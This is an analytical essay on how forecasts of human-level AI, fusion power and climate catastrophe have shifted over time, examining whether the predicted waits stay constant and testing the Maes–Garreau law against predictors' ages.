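In 1999, Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, and he repeated that date in books published in 2005 and 2024. His predicted wait fell from 30 years to 24 to 5, or one year for each year that passed (a slope of −1). Keeping the same date is coherent if he never thought an early arrival likely. That is plausible because he derives the date from the growth of computing power, so it stays fixed as long as that trend holds.

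Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has changed his mind much more often. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects his statements since 2018. The table lists some of them, with slopes calculated from the dates. A year given without a month counts as the middle of that year, which is the group's convention.

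| Forecast made in | Median date for AGI | Waiting time | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 years | −18 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.6 years | −2.4 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years | −1 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 years | +2.4 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3.2 years | about −7 |
| November 2026 | around the start of 2028 | about 1 year | about −3 |

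The first row is uncertain because Kokotajlo had only given a 30% chance by 2040, and the group guessed the median from that. The 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. The last row uses the middle of the whole team's range, which may not be exactly his own median.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in both directions, for reasons he stated at the time. In early 2025 he moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of a colleague's argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real research work. The table shows that he expected to wait 4.6 years in December 2022 and 4.9 years in January 2026. In between, he kept a fixed date for two years and then moved it later by more than three years, but someone who saw only those two forecasts would conclude that he always thought AGI was five years away.

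His co-author, Eli Lifland, forecast 2060 in 2021. He reached 2031 in April 2025, went back to 2035 that November, and moved earlier again in 2026. He says he discounted early dates in 2021 because he thought that people who work on AI safety are selected for expecting them. He attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. The forecast alone doesn't show whether this was a reasonable way to learn from well-informed colleagues or a response to social pressure.

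### The most likely year and the median year

Newspapers made the 2025 shift to later forecasts look larger than it was. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was their *modal* year, the single most likely one, and they note that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive only slightly before the most likely year but decades after it. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

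When the group published new medians the following winter, several papers compared them with the old mode, which made Kokotajlo's date appear to slip by three and a half years, from 2027 to December 2030. Comparing his old and new medians gives a slip of two and a half years. Some reports also treated the default output of the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the website then used Lifland's settings. That output came from running the model once with every input at its median, so it need not match either the mode or the median of many runs with varied inputs.

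Slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario predicted explains only a small part of how much Kokotajlo's forecast lengthened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Suppose someone fully believed the scenario and restarted it each year from wherever the world had got to. At 65% of the pace, their wait would have shrunk by 0.65 years per year, and their predicted date would have slipped by about four months each year. Kokotajlo's median slipped by more than three years in 2025, so most of the change must have come from a new view of how far there was to go.

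### How the dates moved earlier in 2026

For its 2026 updates, the group forecast a nearer milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had been growing faster than they expected, so they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

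Kokotajlo also changed his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced this to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or roughly six months at his new rate. Around a third of his eighteen-month shift therefore came from a judgement about what the milestone requires.

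*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets out a simpler calculation that the group was also using by August. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, an "uplift" of 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The calculation assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Rising from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The growth that Anthropic's staff reported in surveys implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027.

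Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he put a 10% chance on dates after October 2070. They share a model and most of their evidence, yet their medians differed by more than two years. Lifland's range covers most of the proposed dates.

The August update also changed what the AI Futures Project was forecasting. Its members had not previously agreed whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing development. The group decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. This would move the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown, even without any news about AI. The group says its dates had become only slightly earlier since April, so the effect was probably small, but it would distort a comparison with older forecasts.

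The largest revision followed in November. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR estimated that scores on an internal index of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

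In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, which they define as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task, would arrive before 2028.

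Even Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4%. A result this unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt the model as well as to use it to update the forecast. The main new calculation nevertheless kept the old model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those futures, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. A simple extrapolation of research ability gives July 2027, and one based on how much faster employees say they work gives mid-2028. The group also looked for errors in its model but reached no firm conclusions. The direction of the revision is well supported, but reasonable methods still give dates more than a year apart, and that gap is longer than the wait they are meant to estimate.

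### Did the evidence justify shorter waits?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that forecasters had underestimated progress. If they had shortened their waits because they were excited, their short-range predictions should have been too optimistic. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, belongs to the LEAP panel and included his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the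 two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd thinks he went wrong by assuming that progress would fall halfway back to its slower rate before 2024, and by treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

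Counting only the year-end forecasts that have already failed by October would exaggerate how often people were too slow, because a forecast that was too low can fail early, while one that was too high stays open until December. Todd suspects that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion will prove too high, for example, but it can't be scored yet. With errors as large as 94% against 32%, though, this bias can't account for the whole result.

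The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Even a forecast with a thirty-year median that assumes the same chance of success each year until the problem is solved gives only a 4% chance of a solution that soon.

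The LEAP panel's answers to a similar question help estimate how much this should change someone's views. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. If each group assumed a constant yearly chance until a solution was found, the optimists gave about 10% to the first year and the pessimists about 2.4%. A solution within roughly a year was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimists' view. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should, after such a solution, have put about 80% of their trust in the optimists.

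That is strong evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about human-level AI, because someone can expect AI to prove theorems soon and still doubt that it will soon run a business. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tested the connection more directly. It found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Good short-range predictions therefore don't show whose long-range view is right. Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued for waits of several decades, can accept rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that most of the work needed for human-level AI lies outside them.

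I think the shortening was partly justified. Progress was faster than nearly everyone expected, including people with early dates, and a coherent forecaster surprised in that direction should usually expect human-level AI sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the remaining distance the benchmarks measure, and we can't determine that from Todd's scores. Effects on employment and economic output have so far been small, as Todd and most other forecasters predicted.

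### Milestones and a receding goal

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues that milestones are a misleading guide to how close human-level AI is. In his account, each time AI reaches a milestone, people learn that it didn't need some of the abilities they thought the milestone required. They then see that human-level AI needs more than they had thought, so the remaining distance hardly shrinks.

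A made-up example shows how this affects the slope. Suppose human-level AI seems to need four more advances, each taking five years, so the predicted wait is twenty years. If each completed advance reveals the need for another on average, there are always four left and the slope is 0. If every second advance does, the slope is −0.5. But a forecaster who has seen this happen several times should start to allow for it. In the second case, four visible advances mean eight in total, so the forecaster should predict forty years and then count down. Newman's mechanism can explain why people who keep being surprised in the same way predict a constant wait, but it doesn't justify that prediction.

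There is some sign that the goal has moved. Writers on AI call their expected waits "timelines", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observes that the word now usually refers to some form of superintelligence, a system that does nearly everything better than people. Ten years ago it would more often have meant human-level AI. Comparing timelines from the two periods would miss part of the progress. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the definition stayed the same from 2016 to 2023 and the expected wait still fell from 45 years to 24. Kokotajlo's lower bar for the Automated Coder also counts against Newman's view, since in that case an impressive model made the goal seem closer.

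Newman's point is most persuasive for the last stretch of the AI Futures Project's forecast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar but more specific objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), which points out that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. If a superhuman AI researcher would still lack data and experience in other fields, METR's measurement doesn't show how long that last stretch would take.

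He also doubts the size of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to twelve times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep current AI rather than go back to an older model. By his estimate, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have bought more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a major cause.

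These are good reasons to keep the probability for 2027 below what the AI Futures Project gives, but not to return to a forecast of twenty years. Mowshowitz also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, one had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks many of November's revisions were overdue, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. If he is right, those forecasters' predictions before November were not coherent, since they could have foreseen that they would soon move their dates earlier.

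### Who has stopped saying twenty years

The predicted wait is clearly no longer constant among forecasters who publish regular updates. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI was decades away in 2018 and 2021, and they now discuss whether it will take one year or a few. On Metaculus, the wait had already fallen to ten years by 2023. The case is less certain for surveyed researchers. Their predicted wait fell from 38 years to 24 in 2023, which is within the range the joke describes, but one estimate in the twenties after such a fall does not show a constant wait. Erdil and others still expect a long wait, and we would have to follow their forecasts over time to see whether it shortens as the years pass.

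Forecasts of short waits can be tested sooner. Under a memoryless forecast with a median of one year, the chance of still waiting after three years is 1 in 8. With a median of twenty years, equally strong evidence against the forecast would take sixty years. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing development, so a pause would leave them untested. Without a pause, a group that still said "next year" in 2030 would have repeated the old pattern with a much shorter wait.

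## Fusion power and climate catastrophe: two other dates that seemed to recede

When engineers tell the joke about fusion power, they usually say thirty years instead of twenty. A fusion plant would generate electricity by merging light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and governments have funded research towards one since the early 1950s. To test the joke, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion power was. They took the middle of any range and separated the estimates for a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, from those for a commercial plant. They fitted lines and curves to each set.

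Their conclusion quotes four points on the curve for a demonstration plant. The last two columns of the table follow from those points.

| Year | Fitted wait | Implied date | Change in the wait per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | +0.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | −0.05 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | −1.0 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking" and that progress is accelerating. The expected wait grew in the first decade, stayed the same in the second and shrank in the third, but only because the expected date stopped moving later. But over thirty years of research, the wait fell by only a year and a half.

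### How much the fusion data can show

The straight-line fits are less encouraging than the curves. In them, the predicted wait fell by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial plant. The paper's text assigns these slopes to the wrong milestones, but recalculating them from the quotations confirms the version in its table. Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce slopes at least this steep about 21% and 17% of the time, respectively. Extended forward, the lines reach zero in about 2105 and 2100.

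The curves are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.004, but only one of the 23 figures behind the demonstration curve predates 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The fitted wait of 19.3 years in 1992 rests largely on that remark. The curve is also a parabola that reaches zero in both 1981 and 2031, although no fusion plant existed in 1981.

Without the 1989 remark, a straight line fits the remaining figures fairly well. The wait falls from about 32 years in 2000 to 19 in 2022 (p ≈ 0.02), while the predicted date slips from 2032 to 2041. This seems the fairest reading of the demonstration figures, but it is also fragile. Leaving out one 2004 estimate of 26 to 66 years flattens the slope from −0.57 to −0.39, which is no longer significant.

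About 11 of the 26 commercial figures are quotations of the joke itself, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", partly because the search used phrases like "years away" and "always years". Takeda and colleagues argue that writers choose which version of the joke to quote, so the number reflects the writers' own views. That can't be right for a 2011 book that mentioned the fifty-year joke to dispel it, but which the data record as a forecast of fifty years.

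Their argument has some merit, though, because the joke has changed over time. The number of years in it was 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 in every example from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. The other 15 commercial figures rise and fall in much the same way, averaging 36 years in 1989–92, 54 in 1998–2012 and 22 in 2016–22. So the pattern doesn't depend on the jokes, and people telling the joke seem to have matched its number to the forecasts of the day.

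Other physicists have drawn the opposite conclusion from much of the same data. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, drew straight lines through forecasts from 1986 to 2025 and inferred that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. They favour rival approaches, on which Rafelski holds patents, and expect a reactor of another kind to be running before 2039, a wait of at most 13 years.

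Some of the recent predictions of a short wait come from private companies, which have to attract investors. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists several company dates that have passed. Tri Alpha was to have a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype within five years. In the industry's latest survey, 71% of 56 companies expect a fusion plant to supply the grid "by the 2030s" (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). About three in four said the same in 2022. The predicted decade has not changed, which is closer to a fixed date than to a constant wait, but the companies' expectations could slip by several years and still fall in the 2030s.

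### As far away as the research is old

The plasma physicist Peter Turchi remembers a different pattern from his sixty years in the field. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) recalled hearing in the tenth year of research that a reactor would take another ten years. In the twentieth year it would take another twenty, and in the thirtieth another thirty. By 2022 he thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years off. He called this a "self-similar" problem, in which the only time scale is the time already spent.

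The waiting time here is growing, not constant, and the predicted date recedes by two years per year instead of one. A coherent forecaster's predictions should follow this pattern under Gott's rule, or more generally when the hazard is constant but its size is almost completely unknown. Such a forecaster would not find the long wait very surprising either, because the rule gives a programme that has already lasted 10 years a 1 in 7 chance of reaching 70 without success.

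Turchi cites no documents, but his memory can be compared with official American estimates. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traced those estimates through congressional records from the first federal funding in 1951.

| Year | Age of the US programme | Official estimate or target | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 23 years | Demonstration reactor in the late 1990s | about 24 years |
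| 1976 | 25 years | Demonstration reactor in 2005–2010 | 29–34 years |
| 1980 | 29 years | Demonstration reactor by 2000 | 20 years |
| 1984 | 33 years | Practical fusion power | 40–50 years |
| 1990 | 39 years | Commercial fusion by 2025 | 35 years |
| 2000 | 49 years | Commercial plant possible | up to 50 years |

The waits roughly match the age of the programme, except in 1980, when Congress wrote a target into law to speed up the work. The match is partly luck, because the later estimates are for a commercial plant, which is harder to build than a demonstration reactor.

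Turchi's own explanation is that optimism and enthusiasm drive predictions about a technology until it gets past its early stage. That could produce the same numbers as coherent updating, but coherent forecasters would also have allowed for long delays. Under Gott's rule, someone who said "ten years" after the first ten should also have given a 1 in 4 chance of waiting more than another thirty. Turchi doesn't mention any such warnings in the briefings he heard.

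### Dates that depended on a budget

Many fusion researchers blame the missed dates on a lack of money, and their best evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan described five levels of effort instead of giving a single date for a demonstration reactor. They included a maximum programme that aimed for about 1990 and a moderately expanding one that might succeed early in the twenty-first century. At the lowest level, where funding was set arbitrarily, a practical fusion system "might never be built".

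The plan's reference case had a target date of 1998 and would have cost $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars. Going by the budgets Rowberg lists, Congress provided about $4.5 billion in the same dollars between 1978 and 1998, or 29% of that. Funding was close to what the moderate plan required for the first three years, but by 1988 it was a third of that. Congress never appropriated the money that its 1980 law had authorised for a reactor by 2000.

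A forecast of "22 years, if you pay for it" has not failed if nobody pays. It can also stay almost the same for decades, because the waiting time shrinks only as the work gets done. If the 1976 cost estimate was right and every dollar spent counted towards it, about $11 billion of work remained in 1998. That would have taken 15 years at the plan's average rate of spending and about 110 years at the actual 1998 budget. A researcher could therefore have said "about twenty years, with proper funding" in 1976 and "about fifteen" in 1998 without contradiction, while the date expected at current budgets moved into the 22nd century.

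The weak point is the assumption that the cost estimate was right. Rowberg concludes only that, with the money, a demonstration plant could "possibly" have been running on the planned dates. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) disputes the common belief that only funding stands in the way. It argues that a reactor could not breed enough tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that serves as fuel and hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz think a reactor could breed tritium in principle, but they regard doing so, along with capturing the neutrons' energy, as the central unsolved problem. They add that no magnetic device has yet released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel. If problems like these were always going to take decades to solve, more money would have revealed them sooner but would not necessarily have produced a working reactor any sooner.

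Funding and forecasts also affected each other. In 1971 officials told Congress that they might prove fusion scientifically feasible by 1980, and Congress gave them more money than the administration had requested. When officials began saying in the 1980s that fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, support declined, which delayed it further. Officials therefore had a reason to offer early dates, and the conditions they attached don't show that the dates were honest estimates.

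### Warnings of climate catastrophe

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University found a similar pattern in forecasts of climate-related catastrophe, which they reviewed in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), their university's summary, reports 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. On average, the 11 forecasts from before 2000 placed the catastrophe 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones placed it 21 years ahead. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of the forecasts had passed.

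The summary's figures suggest that most of the forecasts were not for about twenty years ahead, although it describes the apocalypse as always about that far off. At most 11 of the 48 expired forecasts can date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had already expired by 2020. Those 37 must have been for dates no more than about twenty years ahead, and most were probably for much nearer dates. If they averaged eight years, the other 31 must have averaged about 37 for the mean of all 68 to be 21. The steady average therefore seems to combine many short deadlines with some very distant dates, whereas the AI predictions have a modest peak around twenty years.

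A failed warning also shows something different from a failed forecast of arrival. People who predict human-level AI or a fusion plant usually expect others to work towards it, while people who warn of a catastrophe hope that others will prevent it, and many such warnings apply only if nobody acts. The then Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless governments took action. If they do act and no collapse follows, the warning may have been correct and useful. The fusion plan had the opposite condition, since its date depended on people acting and lapsed because they did too little.

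This defence has limits. Someone who sets a new deadline after the old one has passed should be able to say what changed, such as a policy that reduced the danger. According to Rode, Charles simply repeated the prediction with a new date. Also, 43% of the forecasts did not mention any uncertainty about the date, which is hard to justify whether or not people act. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists.

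Many of the forecasts also combined a physical prediction with a social one. Seas can rise as expected without causing the predicted disaster if people build defences or move. The expired dates are therefore poor evidence about climate science, as Rode and Fischbeck stress.

Someone warning of a disaster has a reason to date it about twenty years ahead, even with no view of when it would come. In any decade, the date has to be near enough to alarm people and far enough away for action to help. A constant waiting time is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning in a warning than in a forecast of when a technology will arrive, because the date in a warning may never have been an estimate.

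### Which receding dates become famous

Rode and Fischbeck note that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If a forecast of the end of the world came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a list of such forecasts will contain no successes, whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in fifty.

When a technology arrives, people stop joking that it is always decades away, though some still remember the joke. Turchi recalls that engineers used to call electric rocket propulsion thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Anyone who collects examples of receding dates today will find fusion and human-level AI but probably overlook electric propulsion.

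Statisticians call the reverse of this problem the "forecaster's dilemma". Sebastian Lerch told Solar Daily that if we judge forecasters only on the occasions when a disaster happened, "predicting a disaster every time becomes a worthwhile strategy". Similarly, forecasters judged only on technologies that have not arrived would do best to predict that no technology ever will.

Suppose that experts say "twenty years" about each of a hundred technologies, and repeat it every twenty years for those that are still missing. If the experts are good, and half of the missing technologies arrive in each period, 12 or 13 remain after sixty years. If they are far too optimistic, and only a tenth arrive in each period, 73 remain. Either way, each technology that is still missing has had three forecasts and missed three dates. To tell the two cases apart, we have to count the arrivals too, starting from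 a list of forecasts drawn up before the outcomes were known.

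## Do people predict AI just in time for their own lives?

Some people suspect that predictions about AI depend on the predictor's age. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her subject was *mind uploading*, the hope of copying a person's mind into a computer so that it could outlive the body. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading, and she plotted each predicted date against the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, was in the audience. In a passage from his book *Flesh and Machines*, which Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints, he recalls that the two years matched for every predictor, so that uploading would arrive "just in the nick of time".

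Nobody can check the plot, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The story became well known through *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on The Technium by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine. Kelly added a similar observation by the journalist Joel Garreau, who thought that people expect many kinds of technology to arrive within their own lifetimes once it starts to seem achievable. Kelly's law, named after Maes and Garreau, is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

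This is much weaker than what Maes reported. The weak version of the law says only that people predict the technology will arrive before they die, while the strong version says they predict it will arrive shortly before. Kelly did a small check using predictions of the "Singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to foresee. In half of them, the predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. That lifespan is generous, and half falls short of the "most" in the law, so his data hardly support even the weak version.

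Kelly also suggested a reason other than fear of death: people prefer to predict things they can picture, and the world changes so fast that they find it hard to picture life after they are gone. This could produce the weak version, but it wouldn't explain why predicted dates would cluster at the end of the predictor's life.

### What a habit of saying "twenty years" would produce

The weak version is easy to satisfy by accident. Suppose everyone lives to 80, and compare a person who says "twenty years" at any age with one who follows the strong version.

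| Age now | Years left | Wait predicted from habit | Age when AI arrives, from habit | Wait predicted under the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 | just under 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 | just under 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | just under 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 90 | just under 10 |

Anyone under 60 who habitually predicts AI in about twenty years satisfies the weak version, even without wishing to be saved. If predictors' ages are spread evenly between 30 and 70, that is three quarters of those with the habit. Predictions from 60-year-olds barely help distinguish the two explanations, because both give nearly the same wait. Predictions from 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds are more informative, because under the strong version the younger group should expect to wait about forty years longer.

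If the strong version is right and people expect AI just before their own death, each person should keep predicting the same date as they age. Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, when he would be 81, fits this well, though he bases it on trends in computing power. The average waiting time across a whole field could still stay constant. If its predictors average 55 years old in every decade and each expects AI at about age 80, the average wait will always be about 25 years, even though each person's own wait gets shorter.

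### Predictions compared with lifespans

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong version on the 55 predictions in their database for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of them (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, in either direction, and they concluded that the law does not hold. An earlier count in *AI timeline predictions* gave 6 of 37 (16%), using one prediction per person. (The mistake about experts that Sotala later confirmed does not affect these counts, which don't use the expert column.)

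Neither count came with an estimate of what chance would produce. A reader of the 2012 post asked for one, and Sotala replied that, judging by eye, the results looked roughly like chance. A rough calculation supports his impression. In it, predictors have anywhere from 10 to 50 years left to live, with every value equally likely, and their waiting times don't depend on age. The waiting times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 25 years and about two thirds of them between 12.5 and 50. Under these assumptions, about 18% of predictions would fall within five years of the predictor's death, or about ten of 55 and seven of 37. The actual counts were close to this, at twelve and six.

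These data can't rule out that a minority of predictors timed AI to their own deaths. With only 55 predictions, the 12 that Armstrong and Sotala found are compatible with a true share of about a third. To raise the share from 18% to a third, about one predictor in five would have to follow the strong version.

Sotala's comments under the post list all 37 gaps between the predicted date and the predictor's expected death, assuming a lifespan of 80 for anyone not already older. Nine predictions fall in the last eleven years of the predictor's life, counting the year of death. Three fall in the eleven years before that, and six in the eleven years after death. If these 18 predictions were equally likely to fall anywhere in the 33 years, nine or more would fall in the last eleven years of life about 11% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence for the law. One would also expect some bunching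 there without the law, because people often predict waits of around twenty years and many predictors have about that long to live.

The list gives less support to the idea that people predict earlier dates so that they will live to see AI. Someone who wants to see it has no reason to change an honest estimate that already falls within their lifetime. The wish should mainly affect people whose honest estimate falls a little after their expected death, by leading them to predict a date before it. Almost no predictions should therefore fall in the years just after the predictor's expected death. But nine fall 1 to 20 years after it, almost as many as the ten that fall 1 to 20 years before it.

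The same data can also test the weak version. Sotala found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, or 19 of 46 when he counted only each person's earliest prediction. These shares are somewhat too low, because he included people of unknown age only if the date they predicted was so late that they would obviously be dead by then. Of the 37 people on the list, 18 predicted AI by the year of their expected death. If everyone lived to 100, as in Kelly's check, the number would be about 27. Whether "most" predictions fall within a lifetime depends on how long one assumes people will live.

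*AI timeline predictions* mentions a possible tendency, which it calls very weak, for fifty-year-olds to predict AI just within their lifetimes. This would be expected even if nobody thought about their own death, because an ordinary prediction of 20 to 30 years has AI arriving when people of about that age are near 80.

### Whether older people expect a shorter wait

Counting the predicted dates that fall near the end of the predictor's life uses only part of the data. A better test is whether the predicted wait gets shorter as predictors get older. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, the wait should fall by about one year for each extra year of age, whereas a habit of saying "twenty years" would keep it the same at every age.

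In the cleaned database, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and waiting time, which is almost zero. In the strong version, the wait falls by a year for each year of age. If predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, which is a guess, and waiting times have one of 26 years, the strong version would give a correlation of −12/26, or about −0.46. Under the same assumptions, the actual correlation corresponds to a fall of about two weeks for each year of age.

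The few very distant predictions weaken this argument, as they do for the correlation between waiting time and year of writing. If they raise the standard deviation to 70 years, the strong version implies a correlation of −0.17. With about 60 predictions, chance can move a correlation by up to 0.25 in either direction, so a correlation of −0.017 would not rule out the strong version.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of who chooses to make public predictions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which found no significant relationship between seniority (years since starting a PhD) and the expected wait. Researchers one standard deviation more senior gave waits about 10% longer, the opposite of what the law predicts, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

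This test also has limited power, because most of the respondents were young. Suppose that a typical respondent has 50 years left to live and that one standard deviation of seniority is seven years. The strong version of the law then predicts that a researcher one standard deviation more senior, with 43 years left, gives a wait about 14% shorter. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, that is a difference of −0.15, whereas the estimate is +0.10 with a standard error of 0.13. The estimate is nearly two standard errors from the prediction, which is evidence against the strong version but not conclusive.

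The result of the 2019 survey was slightly different. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used years since a respondent's first degree as a stand-in for age. Older researchers gave somewhat shorter waits, but the effect was not significant (coefficient −0.089, standard error 0.077). If the scale is similar to that of the 2016 survey, this result is compatible both with no effect of age and with the strong version.

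The change between surveys is more revealing than either of these results, and it counts against the strong version. The 2016 respondents had a median career of six years, so a typical respondent was probably in their early thirties and could expect to live another 45 to 50 years. Their combined forecast was a wait of 45 years, which fits the strong version well, but it averages very different forecasts. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected to wait 30 years and those from North America 74, a much larger gap than any difference in lifespan. By 2023 the forecast wait in the same series of surveys had fallen to 24 years, a drop of 21 years in seven, which ageing among researchers can't explain.

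*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed a random sample of 1,026 adults in Sweden in 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people, and most of them expected this to take more than 20 years. Age had no significant overall effect on whether respondents were optimistic, ambivalent or sceptical about AI. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not use the question about human-level machines to classify respondents. The longest wait respondents could choose was also "more than 20 years", which for a 30-year-old could mean well within their lifetime or long after it.

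### Hopes for AI and hopes for survival

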